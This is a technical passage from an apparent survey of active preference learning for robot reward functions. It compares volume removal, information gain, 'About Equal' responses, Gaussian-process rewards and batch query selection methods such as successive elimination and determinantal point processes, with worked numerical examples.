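Katz and colleagues also made the simulated expert give wrong answers at random. An error rate of 10% did little harm. At 20% the learner needed more queries but still came close to the true weights after about 40, and at 30% it no longer approached them. These errors were equally likely on every query, whereas Katz and colleagues expect real experts to make more mistakes when the policies are similar. Showing people clearly different options should therefore reduce their mistakes, and the test leaves out this main advantage.

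The distance between two weight vectors is also an imperfect measure of how different the resulting behaviour looks. If both vectors have the same optimal policy, the expert sees two identical sets of landings, however far apart the weights are. Katz and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing the available accelerations so that even small changes in the reward would produce different policies. In other tasks, a designer might have to measure how much the trajectories themselves differ.

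### Keeping a demonstration in the query

Palan and colleagues proposed another remedy, Iterated Correction, as part of DemPref, their method for learning from both demonstrations and comparisons. They were concerned that both trajectories in a query can be so far from what the person wants that comparing them reveals little. In Iterated Correction, the person ranks two generated trajectories together with one of their own demonstrations. If a generated trajectory ranks first, it replaces the demonstration in the next query, so each query contains at least one reasonable option.

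The probability of a ranking comes from the Plackett-Luce model, which applies the softmax repeatedly. The person first picks the best of the three trajectories and then the better of the remaining two. The learner chooses the generated trajectories to maximise the volume removed by the least favourable ranking:

max over generated trajectories of min over rankings σ of E[1 − P(σ | w)].

This objective still has the flaw described in the theorem. If both generated trajectories are copies of the demonstration, each of the six rankings has probability 1/6, and the query removes 5/6 of the volume whatever the person answers. No query can guarantee more, because the six predicted probabilities add up to 1, so at least one must be 1/6 or higher. Iterated Correction ensures that one option is reasonable, but not that the others differ from it.

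Iterated Correction sped up learning in simulation. Palan and colleagues tested it on driving and on landing a spacecraft, starting from either the best or the worst of 100 generated demonstrations. The improvement was statistically significant in all four settings except landing the spacecraft from the best demonstration. The table shows roughly how many queries the learner needed without Iterated Correction to match its accuracy after ten queries with it.

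| Demonstration | Driving | Spacecraft |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | far more than 25 | 20 |
| High quality | 20 | 15 |

Some of this gain may come from the rankings, since ranking three trajectories can convey up to 2.6 bits, compared with 1 bit for choosing between two. If the learner without Iterated Correction showed ordinary pairs, as the standard method does, the experiment can't separate the effect of the demonstration from the effect of the ranking. Another experiment in the same paper suggests that rankings matter, because a learner that received rankings of three trajectories did as well as one that received only the favourite out of five.

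Palan and colleagues said that good demonstrations helped less because volume removal favors options that are as diverse as possible. It would then rarely generate trajectories that improve on a good demonstration, because these tend to resemble the demonstration. The theorem undermines this explanation, since options with no diversity also reach the maximum score.

Their study did not test whether the remedy makes questions easier for people, because the 15 participants trained a robot arm with DemPref but without Iterated Correction. One participant found the queries hard to interpret and wanted the system to point out, for example, which trajectory was better at avoiding collisions.

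## Information gain: questions that are informative and easy to answer

Information gain corrects the flaw in volume removal by subtracting the uncertainty that comes from the person's indifference, leaving only the learner's uncertainty about the reward. The idea dates from 1956, when the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed judging an experiment by its expected information. A reward learner applies it by asking the query that it expects will reduce the entropy of its posterior the most.

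### From the entropy of the reward to the entropy of the answer

To apply this idea literally, a learner would update its posterior for each possible answer to every candidate query and measure the entropy of each result. With a pool of 500,000 pairs, it would need a million updates before every question. Entropy is also hard to estimate from samples when there are many parameters. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoided both problems by rearranging the objective so that it contains only entropies of the answer. For a question with two possible answers, each of these entropies depends on a single probability.

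Write q for the answer. The information gain is the entropy of the weights now, minus their expected entropy after the answer:

I(w; q) = H(w) − E[H(w | q)] = E[log₂ (P(w | q) / P(w))].

By Bayes' rule, P(w | q) / P(w) equals P(q | w) / P(q), where P(q) is the probability of the answer averaged over the learner's current distribution. Substituting this gives

I(w; q) = E[log₂ (P(q | w) / P(q))] = H(q) − E[H(q | w)].

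H(q) is the entropy of the predicted answer, and E[H(q | w)] is the average entropy that would remain if the learner knew the reward. A query therefore scores well if the learner can't predict the answer, but a person with any particular reward would answer with confidence. This happens when different candidate rewards make different answers very likely, which is why Houlsby and colleagues called the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD).

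Two older methods also look for questions with unpredictable answers. Maximum entropy sampling uses H(q) alone, so it can mistake noise for disagreement. Query by committee draws several candidate models and picks the question on which their predicted answers are most evenly split. It can make the same mistake because it counts a prediction made with 51% confidence as much as one made with 99%.

Houlsby and colleagues compared BALD with these methods and six others, including random selection, on three artificial and eight real classification datasets and three preference datasets. One artificial dataset had a block of noisy points on the boundary between the classes, and maximum entropy sampling and committee voting both did badly on it. But on many of the real datasets, maximum entropy sampling did as well as BALD, which the researchers took as a sign that the data contained little noise.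 BALD chose some of its first few questions poorly. The researchers thought fixed settings in the model might be the cause, and suggested choosing these questions at random.

Without noise, H(q | w) is zero for every w, so the information gain equals the entropy of the predicted answer. For two options, this entropy increases as the answers' probabilities get closer to equal. Volume removal follows the same order, so the two methods rank all queries identically. Any advantage of information gain over volume removal must come from how it handles errors and indifference.

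### Two queries compared

Suppose two rewards, w₁ and w₂, are equally likely. In the first query of the table, a person with either reward would choose at random. In the second, a person with w₁ would choose A with probability 0.95, and a person with w₂ would choose it with probability 0.05.

| P(A) under w₁ and w₂ | Entropy of the predicted answer | Expected entropy once the reward is known | Information gain | Volume removal |
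|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.5 |

Volume removal gives the two queries the same score, although an answer to the second would raise the probability of one reward from 0.5 to 0.95. An easy question can also have no information gain. If a person would choose A with probability 0.95 under either reward, the question is just as easy, but both entropies are 0.29 bits, so the gain is zero.

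With M weight vectors sampled from the posterior, the learner estimates the gain as

(1/M) Σ_q Σ_w P(q | w) log₂ (M · P(q | w) / Σ_w′ P(q | w′)).

The outer sum runs over the possible answers, and the inner sums run over the samples. In the second query above, M is 2 and the probabilities of answer A add up to 1. Answer A then contributes 0.95 × log₂ 1.9 + 0.05 × log₂ 0.1, which is 0.88 − 0.17 = 0.71. Answer B contributes the same, and dividing the total by 2 gives 0.71 bits.

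Computing information gain takes about as much computation as volume removal, because both use the probability of every answer under every sampled w. A query that shows two identical trajectories scores zero, which is the lowest possible score because mutual information cannot be negative.

### Simulations on four tasks

*Asking Easy Questions* compared this objective with volume removal on four simulated tasks:

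- LDS, an abstract linear system with six state variables and three controls
- Driver, a car sharing the road with another vehicle
- Tosser, a robot that hits a falling capsule towards a set of baskets
- Fetch, a robot arm that reaches for an object among obstacles

For each task, the researchers drew 100 true reward vectors at random. A simulated teacher answered according to the softmax choice model, and the learner chose its questions from the pool of 500,000 random pairs in the previous section. The researchers measured progress with the averaged cosine that Sadigh and colleagues used in 2017.

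The learner learned faster with information gain than with volume removal on all four tasks. The teacher also made fewer mistakes answering information gain's questions, especially early on. But the teacher made only slightly fewer mistakes on them than on random questions, so most of the difference in ease came from volume removal choosing unusually hard questions.

The teacher's errors followed the same choice model that the learner used to select questions and interpret answers. These results therefore show how well information gain works when the learner's model of the person is correct.

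### Letting people answer "About Equal"

Someone who sees no difference between two options has to guess if the only answers are A and B. *Asking Easy Questions* also tested a version with a third answer, "About Equal". Its choice model has a parameter δ for the smallest difference in reward that a person can perceive:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − (R(A) − R(B)))),

P(About Equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) · P(A) · P(B),

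where P(B) has the same form as P(A) with the two rewards swapped. If δ is 0, the third answer has probability zero and the model reduces to the logistic one. The simulations used δ = 1:

| R(A) − R(B) | P(A) | P(About Equal) | P(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

When two options differ in reward by 2, the logistic model predicts that the person will pick the worse one with probability 0.12. Allowing the third answer lowers this to 0.05, but the person also picks the better option less often.

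The third answer helped both objectives in simulation, and information gain stayed ahead. Volume removal improved because a pair of identical trajectories no longer had the highest possible score, though it came close. With δ = 1, such a pair removes 0.64 of the volume in expectation, and the maximum for three answers is 0.67. With δ = ln 2, or about 0.69, all three answers would be equally likely and the pair would reach the maximum again. The information gain from such a pair is zero for any δ.

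The researchers repeated the simulations with a learner that discarded every "About Equal" response, to test whether the benefit came only from fewer wrong answers. This learner was slower on Driver, Tosser and Fetch, so the response itself is informative. An "About Equal" response means that the two trajectories have similar rewards, which the learner cannot tell from a choice between A and B. On LDS, discarding these responses made little difference.

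A real user's δ is unknown. In another simulation, each teacher had a δ between 0 and 2, and the learner estimated it together with the weights. The learner did better when it was given δ, but even when it had to estimate δ, it did better with the third answer than without it. Some of its questions may have served to estimate δ, since it scored questions by what they would reveal about both δ and the weights. Scoring them only by what they would reveal about the weights takes much more computation, because the learner then needs a separate set of weight samples for each sampled δ.

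### What people said about the questions

In *Asking Easy Questions*, 15 people also answered questions for Driver and Tosser, and 12 did so for a physical Fetch robot. For each task, a participant answered 15 questions chosen by information gain and 15 chosen by volume removal, in random order and without knowing which method had chosen each question. After each question, they rated how easy it was to choose on a seven-point scale and said whether they could tell the options apart.

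Participants rated the information gain questions easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). Volume removal produced several pairs that people could not tell apart, and information gain avoided these. The difference was significant on Driver and Tosser. These ratings are better evidence of ease than the simulated error counts because they come from people rather than the choice model.

For Driver and Tosser, participants then compared two final trajectories, each optimised for the reward learned from one set of 15 questions. They significantly preferred the trajectory based on the information gain questions (p < 0.05). The researchers left Fetch out of this comparison because optimising its trajectories would have taken too long.

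The study didn't include random questions for comparison, so it can't show how much active selection helped. To encourage consistent answers, it also had participants rank the features, described in plain language, before they started. Users who haven't thought about their priorities beforehand may answer less consistently and benefit less from well-chosen questions.

### Greedy choice and when to stop

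*Asking Easy Questions* gives a guarantee for greedy selection like the one for volume removal, but for information instead of volume. The proof again relies on submodularity, or diminishing returns. Mutual information has this property on average over the answers if the learner fixes all its questions in advance and the answers are independent given the reward. But the learner chooses each question after seeing the previous answers, and a particular answer can make another question more informative.

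The paper's stopping rule has the same problem. Each query has a cost in bits, for example to account for the user's time, and the learner chooses the query with the highest information gain minus cost. According to the theorem, it should stop if and only if this difference is negative for every available query.

A small example contradicts this. Let x and y be two independent fair bits that the learner wants to know, and suppose that three queries are available:

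- The first reports x, with an error rate of 10%. It is worth 0.53 bits.
- The second reports y if x is 0, and otherwise returns a coin flip. It is worth 0.5 bits.
- The third reports y if x is 1, and otherwise returns a coin flip. It is also worth 0.5 bits.

If every query costs 0.6 bits, the best net value is −0.07 and the learner stops under the rule. Suppose it asks about x anyway and gets the answer 0. Then x is 0 with probability 0.9, and the query that reports y when x is 0 is worth 0.9 bits. If the answer is 1, the third query is worth 0.9 bits instead. Either way, the learner gains 0.53 + 0.9 = 1.43 bits from two queries that cost 1.2 in total, a net gain of 0.23.

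A second query chosen in advance would be worth 0.9 bits after one answer to the first query and 0.1 bits after the other, which averages to the original 0.5. The proof relies on this average, but a learner that waits for the first answer can pick whichever query is worth 0.9 bits every time.

A linear reward with logistic choices can produce this situation. Suppose there are three features, and the first weight is 1 or −1 depending on x. If x is 0, the second weight is 1 or −1 depending on y, and the third is 0. If x is 1, the second and third weights are swapped. A choice between two trajectories that differ only by 2.2 in the first feature reveals x with an error rate of 10%. A choice between two that differ only by 10 in the second feature reveals y almost perfectly if x is 0, but the person is indifferent if x is 1.

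The rule can err only by stopping too early, because asking a query with positive net value is better than stopping. In the example, a greedy learner with no costs would ask about x and then choose the matching query, which is the best plan for two questions, so the example doesn't show greedy selection doing badly. The submodularity argument still supports a weaker guarantee, which compares the greedy learner with the best list of questions fixed in advance, not with the best adaptive plan.

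In simulations, the stopping rule ended learning close to the best point on every task, both with a constant cost and with a cost that was lower for pairs differing mainly in one feature. The researchers had set the size of the costs using 100 other simulated users, so that the net value would reach zero around when learning levelled off. The simulations test whether the rule stops a greedy learner at a good moment, but not whether a learner that planned ahead could have gained more by continuing.

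### Earlier results on noisy answers

Nine years earlier, *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) had shown that greedy information gain can do far worse than an adaptive plan. In its example, the learner has to find out which of, say, 1,024 classes is the true one. The most useful tests each reveal one binary digit of the class number, but a hidden switch can invert their results. Another test reveals the position of the switch. Neither kind of test gives any information about the class on its own, so a learner that scores tests by what they immediately reveal about the class ignores both and checks the classes one at a time, which takes more than 500 tests on average. Testing the switch first and then the ten digits takes 11 tests.

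The switch acts like an error shared by many answers. The reward learners in this line of work model errors as independent given the weights, so the example does not apply to them directly. It applies more closely if the choice model has an unknown parameter, such as δ, that affects every answer, and the learner scores questions only by the information they give about the weights.

Golovin and colleagues proposed a different objective, EC². It considers every pair of hypotheses from different classes and favours tests that rule out at least one member of as many pairs as possible, weighted by probability. The expected cost is at most 2 ln(1/p) + 1 times that of the best plan, where p is the probability of the least likely hypothesis. With 2,048 equally likely hypotheses, the factor is about 16. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) notes that when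 tests are noisy, some of these pairs may remain even after the learner has run every test.

They also tested a faster approximation of EC² in a setting close to preference queries. Each question asked a simulated person to choose between two lotteries, and the goal was to identify which of four economic theories described the person's choices. Over 1,000 simulated people with softmax errors, information gain identified the right theory more often than random questions did, and the approximation did better still. Uncertainty sampling, and a method that eliminates as much probability mass as possible, did significantly worse than random questions. Volume removal resembles both of these methods, so the result agrees with later criticism of it. When the parameters of the theories were also uncertain, information gain did marginally better than the approximation, so the stronger guarantee of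 EC² did not give its approximation a consistent advantage.

### Rewards that are not linear

Information gain can be derived without assuming a linear reward, but the sampled formula is convenient because the learner can draw weight vectors once and use them for every candidate pair. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to rewards that can be any smooth function of the features. It used a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points follow a joint normal distribution. A kernel determines how strongly the values at two points are correlated. With the paper's kernel, trajectories with similar features tend to have similar rewards, so an answer about one pair also gives the learner some information about nearby trajectories.

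For the choice model, they replaced the logistic curve with the cumulative normal distribution Φ, which has nearly the same shape. The posterior is then no longer a Gaussian process, so they approximate it with one. Drawing many functions for every candidate trajectory would be slow, but Houlsby and colleagues had derived a close approximation that needs no samples. Let μ and s² be the mean and variance of the reward difference under the posterior, in units where the noise in the person's choice has variance 1. The information gain is then about

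h(Φ(μ / √(s² + 1))) − C exp(−μ² / (2(s² + C²))) / √(s² + C²),

where h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer with probability p, and C = √(π ln 2 / 2), or about 1.04.

If the learner expects no difference between the options (μ = 0) and s² is 1, the gain is 0.28 bits. Raising s² to 4 increases the gain to 0.54 bits. If the learner expects a difference of 2 and s² is 1, the gain is 0.12 bits. Two identical trajectories have μ = 0 and s² = 0, so the gain is zero. The formula in the 2020 paper follows the same pattern, but it uses a noise variance of 2σ² for the entropy of the predicted answer and σ² for the person's remaining uncertainty. As printed, it gives too high a gain for every query whose answer could teach the learner something.

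The simulations used versions of Driver and Tosser in which the true reward was either a linear or a quadratic function of the features. With a linear reward, the linear learner improved faster, but the Gaussian process eventually caught up. With a quadratic reward, the Gaussian process predicted choices better, and the linear learner's results varied widely from run to run. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) found a similar pattern in simulation with another rule for selecting queries. The linear model levelled off with more than 10% of its preference predictions wrong, while a Gaussian process kept improving.

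Active selection also beat random selection in the 2020 simulations, but this depended on the test set. Most trajectories made from random controls are uninteresting because the car creeps back and forth or the robot misses the capsule. Bıyık and colleagues therefore tested the learners on a smaller set of trajectories chosen to differ from one another. They note that random selection can look as good as active selection, or better, when the test set is too large. Uninteresting trajectories then dominate both the test and the random questions, so active selection helps most when the rare trajectories matter.

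The mini-golf study mentioned in the first section had ten participants. Each answered 15 questions for each of three learners, plus five random questions as a test.

| Learner | Test answers predicted correctly | Rating of the robot's best shot (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, active | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear, active | 62% | 3.4 |

The active Gaussian process did significantly better than the other two methods on both measures (p < 0.05). Ten people answered five test questions each, so 74% and 62% accuracy correspond to 37 and 31 correct predictions out of 50. The ratings differ more clearly. Even with actively chosen questions, the linear reward produced worse shots than the Gaussian process did with random ones. On this task, a suitable reward model mattered at least as much as well-chosen questions. However, the method becomes slow with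 many features, and someone still has to choose the features.

### When the learner's assumptions are wrong

A learner that maximises information gain uses the choice model twice, to choose the question and to interpret the answer. *Asking Easy Questions* identifies the accuracy of this model as the method's main limitation. Suppose that, in the earlier query with answer probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, the person can't tell the options apart and guesses. The true gain is zero, but the learner would still expect 0.71 bits. After the answer, it would be 95% sure of one of the two rewards, with an even chance of being wrong. Because the learner picks the pair with the highest predicted gain from thousands, it may also tend to pick pairs for which the model is most overconfident.

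Statisticians have studied this problem in experimental design generally. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) warns that under a wrong model, expected information gain can favour experiments that look informative but turn out not to be. It proposes choosing the experiment with the best worst case over all models within a set distance of the assumed one. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) replaces the likelihood with a loss function that is less sensitive to errors in the model. This did about as well as the standard method when the model was right, and tended to do better when it was wrong. Neither result concerns preference queries in particular.

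In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) argue that when two options are too different, people can lose any common ground for comparing them. They describe a person's taste as an ideal point in space, and the person prefers whichever option is closer to it. Under a logistic model with constant noise, pairs that are far apart are the easiest to compare, so the learner favours them. In their model, the noise in judging an option instead grows with its squared distance from the ideal point.

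The table gives the probability that a person picks the closer of two options when their ideal point is 1 unit from the midpoint between the options. The noise levels are set so that the models give the same probability in the middle row.

| Distance of each option from the midpoint | Constant noise | Noise that grows with distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 10 | over 0.99 | 0.63 |

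A learner that assumes constant noise would choose the pair in the last row and expect an almost certain answer. If Nadagouda and colleagues are right about people, that answer would be little better than a guess. Both noise models use the same information gain objective, so whether it produces easy questions depends on what the designer assumes makes a question easy.

Errors can also come from a biased judge, for example when a language model compares the pairs in place of a person. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a judge's errors may cancel out over an ordinary sample of comparisons but not over those an active learner selects. A judge that seems unbiased on random pairs may therefore still be biased on the selected ones.

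A wrong prior makes the learner underrate the questions that would correct it. If the learner gives w₁ a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.5, the expected gain of the query with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05 falls from 0.71 bits to 0.04. The learner will probably ask something else, even if w₂ is correct.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) tested a remedy for this in *Asking Smarter Questions*. Their robot starts from demonstrations, and people giving demonstrations tend to focus on some features and neglect others. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may keep it away from the laptop but not think about its distance from people. A learner that treats the demonstrations as evidence about every feature becomes confident about the neglected ones too, and has to use its first questions to correct the mistake.

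The method first uses the variation in the demonstrations to detect which features the person neglected, and a language model to identify which of those are irrelevant to the task. It then makes the prior flat for the neglected features that are relevant, concentrates it near zero for the irrelevant ones, and keeps what the learner inferred about the rest. The learner still chooses questions by information gain, and it asks about the neglected features because most of the uncertainty now lies there. The robot can also tell the person which features to focus on, and the choice model then leaves out all the others.

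In simulations with a robot arm, the corrected prior outperformed the standard active learner by up to 30.8% when there were few queries. In a user study, the corrected prior and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked better together. The user study is a more demanding test of the explanations because the simulated person follows them perfectly. A real person told to focus on the distance to people may still let the laptop influence the choice, and Merker and colleagues' learner would wrongly attribute that influence to the distance.

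## Selecting several queries at once

A learner that chooses its questions one at a time makes the person wait after every answer. Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh (2024) point out in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* that participants in Palan and colleagues' study raised concerns about this delay. The wait is longest when the learner synthesises its queries. For a driving query with two controls and five time steps, the optimiser has to set 20 numbers across the two trajectories, as well as the starting state. For a Fetch robot arm with seven controls and 19 time steps, it has to set 266 numbers, which it could not do in a reasonable time in the 2024 experiments.

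Choosing one query at a time also prevents people from answering in parallel. If ten people want a robot to behave the same way, nine have to wait while the tenth answers, because the next question depends on that answer.

Batch selection avoids both problems. The learner chooses b queries using its current posterior, collects the answers in any order and from any number of people, and updates once. But it has to choose every query in the batch without knowing the answers to the others.

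### Why the highest-scoring queries make a poor batch

The simplest way to fill a batch is to score every candidate and take the top b, but these queries may all be nearly identical. The score changes smoothly with the feature difference ψ, so a query that barely differs from the best one scores almost as well, and a large pool contains many such queries.

For example, the previous section's query with answer probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 scores 0.71 bits. If the learner puts it in a batch twice, the two scores add up to 1.43 bits, although there is only 1 bit to learn about two equally likely rewards. Together the two answers provide 0.88 bits, so the copy adds just 0.17, mainly by guarding against a mistake in the first answer. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) proves that the excess in the summed score, here 0.55 bits, always equals the total correlation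 of the answers, which measures how much they depend on one another.

Comparing every possible batch is out of the question. There are about 2.25 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten queries from only 200.

### Four heuristics on six queries

Bıyık and Sadigh therefore combined the scores of single queries with simple rules for spreading a batch out. Their learner scores all 500,000 pairs in its pool by volume removal, using 1,000 sampled weight vectors. It keeps the best 200 and picks a batch of b = 10 from these. A smaller example, with six preselected queries and a batch of three, is enough to follow the four rules:

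| Query | ψ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, 1.0) | 0.50 |
| 2 | (1.2, 1.0) | 0.49 |
| 3 | (1.0, 1.4) | 0.48 |
| 4 | (3.0, 0.0) | 0.46 |
| 5 | (3.0, 0.5) | 0.47 |
| 6 | (0.0, 3.0) | 0.44 |

Greedy selection takes the three highest scores. It picks queries 1, 2 and 3, which are almost the same question.

Medoid selection groups the queries into b clusters by the distance between their ψ vectors, then takes the medoid of each cluster, the member with the smallest average distance to the others. The clusters here are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5} and {6}, and the medoid of the first is query 1. Queries 4 and 5 are equally central to the second, and the rule does not use 5's higher score to break the tie. Bıyık and Sadigh use medoids instead of cluster averages because an average is usually not one of the preselected queries, may have a lower score, and may not correspond to any feasible pair of trajectories.

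Boundary medoid selection spreads the batch further by discarding every query inside the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would form stretched around all the points. Queries 2 and 3 lie inside it. The learner then clusters the remaining four and again selects 1, 6 and either 4 or 5.

Successive elimination repeatedly finds the two closest queries and removes the one with the lower score, until b are left:

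| Step | Closest pair | Distance | Query removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 0.20 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | 0.40 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 and 5 | 0.50 | 4 |

The batch is 1, 5 and 6. The query with the highest score always survives, because it wins every comparison. Query 6 has the lowest score and survives because it is never part of the closest pair. The rule keeps isolated queries whether they are good or bad, so the preselection has to remove the bad ones first.

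Distance between ψ vectors is an imperfect measure of redundancy. Swapping trajectories A and B asks the human the same question but turns ψ into −ψ, which can be far from ψ. A pool of random pairs will contain many whose vectors are nearly opposite, and none of the rules as published would treat these as duplicates. Using the smaller of the distances to ψ and −ψ would fix this.

### How much time batching saves

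Bıyık and Sadigh reported the average time to generate one query:

| Task | One at a time (seconds) | Successive elimination (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | 79.2 | 5.5 |
| Lunar Lander | 177.4 | 4.1 |
| Mountain Car | 96.4 | 3.8 |
| Swimmer | 188.9 | 4.1 |
| Tosser | 149.3 | 3.9 |

The other three heuristics were about as fast. A Stanford AI Lab blog post about the work reports a speed-up of 15 to 50 times. A person answering 60 queries on Swimmer would wait more than three hours with the slower method and about four minutes with the faster one.

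These figures combine the effects of batching and of switching to a pool, because the one-at-a-time learner synthesised its queries while the batch learner searched a pool generated in advance. Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge that this may bias the comparison. A rough calculation can separate the two effects. All four heuristics take nearly the same time, so most of that time probably goes into drawing weights and scoring the pool, which the learner does once per batch. This work takes about 55 seconds on Driver and 41 on Swimmer, and a learner that picked single queries from the pool would have to repeat it for each one. Batching would then account for a factor of about ten on both tasks, and the switch to a pool for a further factor of 1.4 on Driver and 4.6 on Swimmer.

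The overall speed-up for a user is smaller than the speed-up in selecting queries, because people also take time to answer. Katz and colleagues estimate 15 minutes for 40 queries, or about 22 seconds each. If people took that long to answer on Driver, each query would take about 102 seconds in total with the one-at-a-time learner and 28 seconds with the batch learner, which is less than four times as fast.

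### Which heuristic learned best

The ranking was clearest on LDS, an artificial task whose controls are themselves the features, so the difficulty of steering a robot does not affect the result. The simulated teacher made errors according to the logistic model. The batch methods, from worst to best, were greedy, medoids, boundary medoids and successive elimination. All beat random queries, but none matched the learner that chose one query at a time.

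The last three were significantly better than greedy selection, and successive elimination was significantly better than medoids (p < 0.05). The remaining differences were weaker (p < 0.13). The tests pooled ten runs at nine numbers of queries. Readings from the same run are not independent, so the p-values probably overstate the certainty.

The teacher made no errors on Driver and the other four tasks. Successive elimination was best on Mountain Car and Tosser, and the batch methods were hard to tell apart on the rest. The one-at-a-time learner did worse than the batch learners on Lunar Lander and Tosser. Bıyık and Sadigh suspect that synthesis failed on these two tasks, so the result does not show that ignoring the latest answers helped.

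Ten people also answered 150 queries each for Driver and for Tosser, all chosen by successive elimination. About 70 answers were enough for safe and sensible driving in a scenario with fixed speed, and about 100 for reasonable throws. Most of the learned driving preferences were similar, as expected, since the experimenters had asked for safe and efficient driving. Two people differed: one preferred a collision to leaving the road, and the other regarded some collisions as near misses. In Tosser, people could choose either of two baskets, and the learned weights reflected their different choices. The study shows that the method works with real answers, but without a comparison group it can't show how many answers successive elimination saved.

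### The stated target and the actual one

Bıyık and Sadigh define the ideal batch as the one that maximises

H(I₁, …, I_b | w),

the entropy of the answers given the weights. The blog post describes the objective for single queries in the same way. Taken literally, this is the wrong quantity, because it measures only the noise in the person's answers, which information gain subtracts. *ConBatch-BAL* (2025), which selects batches under a budget, calls this noise term aleatoric uncertainty.

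The literal target would also give no reason to avoid duplicates. Answers are independent once w is fixed, so their joint entropy given w is the sum of their separate entropies given w. Greedy selection would then be optimal, and a batch of ten pairs, each made of two identical trajectories, would maximize the target.

In practice, their learner uses the volume removal score, which rises with H(I), the entropy of the answer when the learner does not know w. The corresponding target for a batch is the joint entropy H(I₁, …, I_b), which penalises duplicates. Asking the 0.95-or-0.05 query twice gives 1.45 bits instead of 2. But two trivial queries still give the full 2 bits, so the flaw in volume removal remains. All four heuristics use distance as a stand-in for the dependence between answers instead of computing a joint entropy.

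### A guarantee that gives batching no credit

The guarantee for batches is weak too. It covers greedy selection and successive elimination, which always include the highest-scoring query. Its bound, b ln(1/ε), has a factor of b because the proof counts only that query in each batch, an assumption that Bıyık and Sadigh call pessimistic.

The bound limits the number of rounds. If one-at-a-time selection needs at most 23 queries to reach some level of volume removal, the batch learner needs at most 23 batches, and so at most 23 updates. Medoids and boundary medoids have no such guarantee because they can discard the best query. The bound would be the same if a batch held one good query and nine useless ones, so it can't be used to explain why successive elimination beats greedy selection or to justify asking a batch of ten instead of its single best query.

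### Determinantal point processes

Successive elimination compares only two queries at a time. A determinantal point process (DPP) instead assigns a probability to every possible batch, which is higher when the batch's queries score well and differ from one another. *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* applied DPPs to preference queries in 2019.

The process starts from a measure of similarity between queries i and j:

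Sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖ψᵢ − ψⱼ‖² / (2σ²)).

The similarity is 1 for identical queries and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate that σ controls. The learner combines it with the scores qᵢ in a matrix called the kernel:

Lᵢⱼ = qᵢ^γ Sᵢⱼ qⱼ^γ.

A larger γ gives the scores more influence, and γ = 0 ignores them. The probability of a batch is proportional to the determinant of the part of L that belongs to its queries. For a batch of two, this is

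Lᵢᵢ Lⱼⱼ − Lᵢⱼ² = (qᵢ qⱼ)^(2γ) (1 − Sᵢⱼ²).

The first factor increases with the queries' scores, and the second approaches zero as the queries become alike. Each query can be drawn as a vector whose length depends on its score, with similar queries pointing in similar directions. The determinant is the squared volume of the box that the vectors span, which is close to zero when two vectors nearly coincide, even if both are long. This volume is unrelated to volume removal.

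With γ = 1 and σ = 1 in the six-query example, queries 1 and 2 have the highest scores but a determinant of only 0.0024. Queries 1 and 5 have a determinant of 0.054, so that batch is about 23 times as likely under the process.

The learner could draw a batch at random from this distribution, but looking for its mode, the most probable batch, is faster. Finding the exact mode is NP-hard, so the learner builds the batch greedily. It starts with the highest-scoring query, then keeps adding whichever query makes the determinant largest. In the example, it starts with query 1 and adds query 5. Query 4 is too similar to query 5, so it adds query 6 and gets the same batch as successive elimination.

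The 2019 paper also introduced a slower search with a better guarantee. It finds a batch of b queries whose determinant is within a factor of e^b of the maximum. With b = 10 this factor is about 22,000, so the guarantee is little help in judging a particular batch. On random test problems, the slower search did at least as well as the greedy one in 93% of cases with batches of three and 97% with batches of 20. The reward-learning experiments used the greedy search because it is much faster.

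### Results in 2019 and 2024

The 2019 experiments still used volume removal to score pairs. They covered the LDS, Driver, Tosser and Fetch tasks, with batches of ten from pools of 100,000 pairs and a simulated teacher that made no errors. The DPP learned significantly faster (p < 0.05) than all four heuristics on every task, except that successive elimination matched it on LDS.

The researchers tuned γ on 100 simulated rewards for each task, then tested on another 100. The best values were 1 on LDS and Tosser, 4 on Fetch and 0 on Driver, so on Driver the scores had no effect on how the DPP chose from the 200 preselected queries. γ had little effect on any task, possibly because the best 200 queries from such a large pool all have nearly the same score, which leaves diversity as the main difference between batches.

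In 2024, Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume removal with information gain, citing the failures that *Asking Easy Questions* had found. They also redefined the ideal batch as the one whose answers together tell the learner most about w:

H(w) − E[H(w | I₁, …, I_b)].

This removes the confusion in the 2018 target, but the heuristics and the DPP did not compute the new target. They used the information gain of each query separately. For comparison, the researchers searched for the best joint batch with simulated annealing, a method that makes random changes and accepts fewer of those that make the batch worse as the search goes on.

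They ran 100 simulated rewards on each of five tasks, with 500,000 pairs in each pool, γ fixed at 1 and an error-free teacher. The overall ranking was:

1. DPP
2. successive elimination
3. simulated annealing
4. boundary medoids
5. medoids
6. greedy selection

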